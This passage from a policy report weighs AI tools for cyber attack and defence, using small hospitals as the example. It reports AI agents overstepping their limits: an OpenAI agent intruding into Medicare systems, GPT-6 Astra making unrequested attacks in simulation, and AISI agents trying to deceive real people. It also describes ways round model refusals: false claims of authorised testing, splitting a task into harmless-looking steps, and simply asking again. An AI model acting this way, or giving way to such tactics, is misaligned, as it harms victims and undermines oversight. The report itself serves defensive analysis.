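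Mistakes also harm attackers less than defenders. Zhuo and colleagues argue that failed attempts and invented results hardly matter to a criminal who wants to profit from a large number of victims. For defenders, every false alarm takes up an engineer's time, and a faulty AI-written fix could take down a hospital's patient records.

Attackers lose some of this advantage once they are inside, because they then have to get through every step unnoticed. A hospital that can't keep every attacker out can therefore still prevent most of the harm if people or software are monitoring its network.

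### Finding flaws and fixing them

The largest public record of defenders using AI to find flaws comes from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which opened the Mythos models to organisations that secure critical software. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that these partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because the data come from a survey of a limited number of partners.

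Those figures count discoveries, and the public count of repairs is much smaller. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined 37,966 findings that Anthropic had reported. Only 217, or about 0.6%, had the status "fixed". Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

The real repair rate is probably higher, because Anthropic had made only about a fifth of the findings public and maintainers may have fixed some flaws without anyone updating the record. The partners' 129,000 flaws are a separate count, presumably including many in software that the partners can repair themselves. VulnCheck also sells vulnerability data, so it has some interest in finding fault with a rival source. Still, its figures show that work builds up at the review stage. There were 1,654 duplicate findings, and the maintainers of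 curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had to read all 34 published reports before rejecting 19 of them as not being vulnerabilities. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes the same burden on maintainers.

VulnCheck could link 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic and knew of only two that attackers had used. Defenders may have fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, or most of the flaws may never have been much use to an attacker. The count can't distinguish between these explanations.

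Defenders do better when the people who find the flaws can also fix them. In a month-long British trial, teams from nine government organisations used AI to search their own published code. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 each. One flaw could have let an outsider run code by posting a comment on a public project page. The teams fixed every critical weakness and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407. However, some findings were already known and under control, and the £13,000 doesn't include the time staff spent checking them.

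The trial also found that the choice of model mattered less than how teams used it. Many models at or near the frontier did about equally well at reading code when each had a narrow task and a later stage challenged its conclusions. This helps organisations that can't get the most restricted models.

AI may eventually speed up repairs as well. Liu and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory pit an attacking agent against a repairing agent over repeated rounds, and report that this raises the share of flaws repaired. But hospitals would still have to install the repairs on their own machines.

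### Why a small hospital gains less

A software maker can find a flaw, fix it once and send the fix to every customer. Northmere can't fix its records system itself, because it doesn't have the code and couldn't safely change it anyway. It benefits from its suppliers' fixes only when it installs their updates.

Northmere could search its own configuration, meaning its accounts, permissions and connections. AISI spent two weeks doing this on a copy of its research platform. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that one model found a five-step route to other users' data for under £150, and that the whole exercise cost less than £1,000 in model fees. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the route.

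A 25-bed hospital could afford the £1,000 but might not have the staff for the work. AISI used its engineering, security and cyber teams. Having a model read the source code took the most staff time, even though it had looked like the easiest method. Experienced engineers had to separate the serious reports from the exaggerated ones. A hospital with two IT staff would get a similar list but have nobody to sort it. Suppliers or a national health service could run such searches for many hospitals at once, which seems a better use of scarce experts than expecting each hospital to hire its own.

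### What organisations can do

The FBI's November notice on ARTEX mostly recommends familiar precautions. According to iAfrica, these include securing internet-facing applications, restricting access to the pages that control cloud systems, reviewing what each application is allowed to do, and limiting how often anyone can query sensitive services. Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* adds that the review should include partners' systems.

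In February, months before ARTEX existed, the FBI published ten similar measures under the name Operation Winter SHIELD, and the American Hospital Association passed them on to hospitals. The measures included retiring unsupported technology on a fixed schedule and managing risk from suppliers. The new tools have made these measures more urgent but haven't changed them much.

The main measures weaken different parts of the argument:

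| Measure | What it changes | Premise it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Faster patching | Fewer known flaws stay open | 1 |
| Stronger login checks | A stolen password is not enough | 1 |
| Changing old keys | Leaked credentials stop working | 1 |
| Separating networks | One machine leads to fewer others | 3 |
| Least privilege | A stolen account can do less | 3 |
| Monitoring | Staff can remove an intruder early | 3 and 5 |
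| Offline backups | The organisation can rebuild its systems | 4 |
| Practised manual working | Care or payments continue in an outage | 4 |

None of them affects premise 2, that AI systems can find and use weaknesses. Only limits on the models themselves could do that.

Stronger login checks have the best measured effect. Microsoft researchers estimated in 2023 that requiring a second proof of identity cut the risk of an account being compromised by about 99%, and by only slightly less when the password had already leaked. They studied Microsoft business accounts, and attackers have since had time to adapt. The FBI now recommends "phish-resistant" methods, such as a physical key that won't work on a fake login page. McLarty (2026) writes in *Operation Winter SHIELD* that the Texas A&M University System told its members in July 2025 to start removing weaker methods. Even the best login check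 wouldn't have protected ConnectWise's customers, because the attackers used the credentials of a backup service, which is a program and can't tap a physical key.

The best evidence on patching is still the PHP case, in which managed hosting companies closed nearly every hole within two days and most owners of cloud servers did not. So patching works when someone competent does it for everybody. It can't help with a zero-day or a medical scanner that has no update.

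Changing old keys takes little effort and would have blocked the route that Vapor Panda's agent took into a Greek government body. CrowdStrike advises changing keys after any suspected exposure, including those in old backups and directory exports, according to National Law Review. Nobody has published how many other intrusions changing keys would have stopped.

Separating networks and limiting access rights have a mixed record against AI. The protections in AISI's hardened test network stopped GPT-5.6 Sol but not the Astra models. These measures are still worth having now, because most attackers seen with ARTEX use cheap models that are probably much weaker than Astra, but the measures may not stay effective for long.

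Least privilege means giving each account and program only the rights it needs. It matters most for services that many organisations share. ConnectWise's backup service, for example, had standing permission to enter customers' accounts. Narrowing such a permission limits what an attacker who steals it can do.

Offline backups and practice at working without computers help whether the intruder is a person or an AI system, and however it got in, but backups can't undo the theft of data. Staff in Mississippi kept hospitals open for nine days by working on paper, though some had never done so before. Practice would probably make such a period safer, but there is no good measurement of how many patients it would save.

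### Three hours to respond

AI agents tend to generate a lot of detectable activity in a network. The FBI tells organisations to look for bursts of automated requests, unexpected changes to credentials or rights, and large transfers of data, according to iAfrica. The security researcher MalwareMustDie has also released free rules for detecting ARTEX.

Whether defenders detect an AI agent depends on their monitoring equipment. In AISI's exercise, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity. A more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other users' credentials. An organisation could therefore pay for monitoring and still miss an agent that made no effort to hide.

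Even a good alarm may come too late. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the FBI has warned that ARTEX's speed leaves defenders little time to coordinate. Suppose Northmere's staff check alerts from nine to five on weekdays, and a three-hour intrusion starts at a random time. The intrusion has a 67% chance of beginning and ending while nobody is at work, and is certain to do so if the attacker chooses a Friday night.

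The FBI also advises organisations to preserve their logs before they revoke stolen credentials, without delaying urgent containment, Soha reports. That's sensible, since a hospital that wipes its records may never learn what the intruder took. But doing both is hard at 3 am, so a small hospital probably needs an outside monitoring service or software that can disconnect a machine automatically.

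### AI agents as defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest test of AI attackers against AI defenders. The researchers let Claude Opus 4.6 attack simulated networks for an hour at a time, first with no defender and then against AI agents that could change passwords, block traffic and isolate machines. They counted how many hidden targets the attacker captured.

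| Defence | Six machines | 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent, on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| One agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent with control of all machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

Defending only part of the network did little to stop the attacker. On the small network, the defending agent secured one web server within five minutes, but the attacker got in through the same flaw on the server next to it. A single agent with control of every machine kept the attacker out completely, and model fees were between $1.31 and $6.41.

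The zeros overstate how well the defenders did, because the scoring counts only captured targets and compromised machines. A defender that shut down a hospital's laboratory system would still get a perfect score. On the larger network, the defenders blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable, which in a hospital would be an outage. One agent locked itself out of the server it was protecting.

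The defenders did less well on a more realistic company network, despite a 30-minute head start, a map and the administrators' passwords. With Opus 4.6 defending, the attacker took three times as long and compromised 45% fewer machines. A smaller model, alias2-mini, spotted the attacker ten times faster but didn't change the passwords, and the attacker compromised 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defence. On a military network, both defenders kept the attacker out, though the network's existing protections helped. The lead researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini, but they report its failures plainly.

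These results show that an AI defender that controls the whole network and acts early can beat an AI attacker of similar strength. They don't show what would happen against Mythos Preview or Astra, which are far stronger than Opus 4.6, or that agents defend better than people. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) compared agents with human defenders, but only five people took part, some facing one kind of attacker and the rest another. The participants had one monitoring dashboard and a form with a fixed list of responses, so they couldn't do everything a real security team would.

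Giving an agent control of every machine also creates new dangers. An intruder who took over the agent would immediately have administrative control, and the agent could shut down a ward by mistake. A hospital might reasonably let the agent lock an ordinary user's account automatically but require a person to approve any change to a clinical system. No one seems to have publicly reported a trial of such agents in a working hospital.

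### Limits on the models

AI developers can make their models less useful to intruders. They train models to refuse harmful requests, and they run classifiers to block dangerous requests and answers. They can also close the accounts of people who misuse a model, or give its strongest abilities only to vetted users.

Refusals are the easiest safeguard to get around. The hackers in Anthropic's 2025 case and the attackers in Taiwan both claimed to be doing authorised tests. A model has trouble checking this claim because penetration testers make the same requests for good reasons. Zhuo and colleagues point out that an attacker can also split the work into steps that look harmless on their own. Classifiers have a similar problem, although a developer can update them without retraining the model.

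Restricted release avoids some of this by checking the person instead of the request. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, expanded on 6 October, has three tiers, all with access to Claude Mythos 5.1:

- Defense, for work such as responding to incidents and analysing malicious software
- Red Team, which adds authorised break-in tests and accepts only organisations
- Specialized, with the fewest restrictions, for a small group that tests systems such as power grids and transfers between banks

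CNA reports that Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each member of the Specialized tier. Hospitals and municipal services can apply for the Defense tier, according to Pplware's *Anthropic liberta o Claude Mythos após descobrir mais de 129 mil falhas*. Anthropic records members' activity to catch abuse.

OpenAI faces the same problem with GPT-6 Astra. The public version has classifiers that AISI switched off for its tests, so an ordinary customer shouldn't get the same performance AISI saw when the model solved the hardened network. The protection depends on how well the classifiers resist a determined user, which AISI couldn't measure with them off.

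Vetting helps only if the defenders who need access get it quickly. Some European banks gained access to Anthropic's restricted models and then lost it because of American export controls, and a small hospital may never apply.

### The open-weight problem

Attackers can avoid all of these checks by downloading an open-weight model, which nobody can monitor or withdraw once it is on the attacker's computer. These models' safeguards are also often weak. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

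In July, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones on hacking tasks. They were also cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. According to the FBI, attackers using ARTEX already prefer DeepSeek's models. The main objection to relying on limits that developers place on their models is therefore that something similar to whatever Anthropic and OpenAI withhold may be free to download within a year.

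The gap may be wider for the most difficult work. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, later tested whether Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could turn 41 flaws in the Chrome browser into working exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it did much worse than the leading American models, though better than GLM-5.2. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block the work. Its weaker performance is more reassuring for a well-defended bank than for a town council, because an attacker with old passwords and a list of unpatched servers doesn't need to exploit Chrome.

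AISI answers the objection by saying that the lag gives defenders time to prepare. It does, but how much that time helps depends on how fast they fix weaknesses. Fortified Health Security put the remediation rate for healthcare organisations at 6.4% in the first quarter of 2026. If that means they fix 6.4% of serious weaknesses per quarter, then in a lead of four to seven months they would fix 8 to 14% of those open at the start. At the rate a year earlier, 23.3%, they would fix 30 to 46%. A large software maker might clear most of its list in that time. For hospitals, the lead is almost no use at the current rate, and raising the rate would help them more than another few months of delay.

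### Should governments restrict open-weight models?

The case for restriction is that release can't be undone, so waiting for evidence of harm would mean acting too late. A developer that finds criminals using a closed model can close their accounts or change the safeguards, but it permanently loses those options when it publishes the weights. ARTEX suggests what would follow. Shivam reports in *ARTEX explained* that copies and adapted versions kept circulating after its developer withdrew it, and that Check Point Research found 2,557 systems that had hosted its control pages.

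One argument against restricting open-weight models is that defenders need them. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient data or a map of its network to a foreign company. Nobody can cut off its access or change the model without warning. Safety researchers also need the weights for some kinds of work. Alias2-mini, which is designed to run on an organisation's own machines, defended the simpler test networks as well as Opus 4.6 did.

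Restriction might not work either. The models that ARTEX users prefer come from Chinese companies, which an American or British law would not bind, and the strongest ones already released will stay available. A rule that stopped only Western developers from publishing could take tools away from defenders while leaving attackers with nearly the same ones they have now.

Both sides have a point, but about different models. Blocking a model that is no better at hacking than those already available to download would achieve almost nothing and would deprive hospitals of a useful tool. But if a model is far better, testing it first and delaying publication if the results are bad could keep new abilities away from criminals for some months. A delay would achieve little without China's cooperation. AISI doesn't claim that any current method guarantees safety, but it thinks combining measures in training,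 safeguards, auditing and access could meaningfully reduce the risk.

### Duties on AI developers

Controls on customers would not have prevented the Medicare intrusion, because OpenAI was running the agent itself. Developers therefore need duties that cover their own agents, including experimental models that the public never sees.

The developer's most basic duty is to tell the victim. OpenAI waited 29 days after documenting the intrusion to email Services Australia. A useful notice would describe the flaw and what the agent read or changed, and go to someone who can act on it that day. The developer should send it before it finishes investigating, with a warning that the findings may change. It would also need to keep full records of its agents' actions to answer the victim's questions.

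The same duty should apply to testers. AISI published a detailed account of its agents' attempts to deceive real people in July, and followed it on 1 October with an update on its security changes and the remaining work. AISI is a public body whose job is to examine risky models. A private testing company might find it harder to admit such a failure to its customers.

Outside checks can find problems that a developer has missed or would prefer not to publicise. In AISI's September test, for instance, GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested attacks in simulation more often than earlier OpenAI models. But outsiders learn little from a pre-release test about what other models are doing inside the company. To catch a case like Medicare, evaluators would need to see the logs of training runs and check that the agents can't reach real systems without permission.

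Australia's parliamentary inquiry has proposed something close to this, along with reporting deadlines, but the details will matter. For example, if a deadline starts only when a company confirms an intrusion, a slow investigation could still leave the victim uninformed for weeks.
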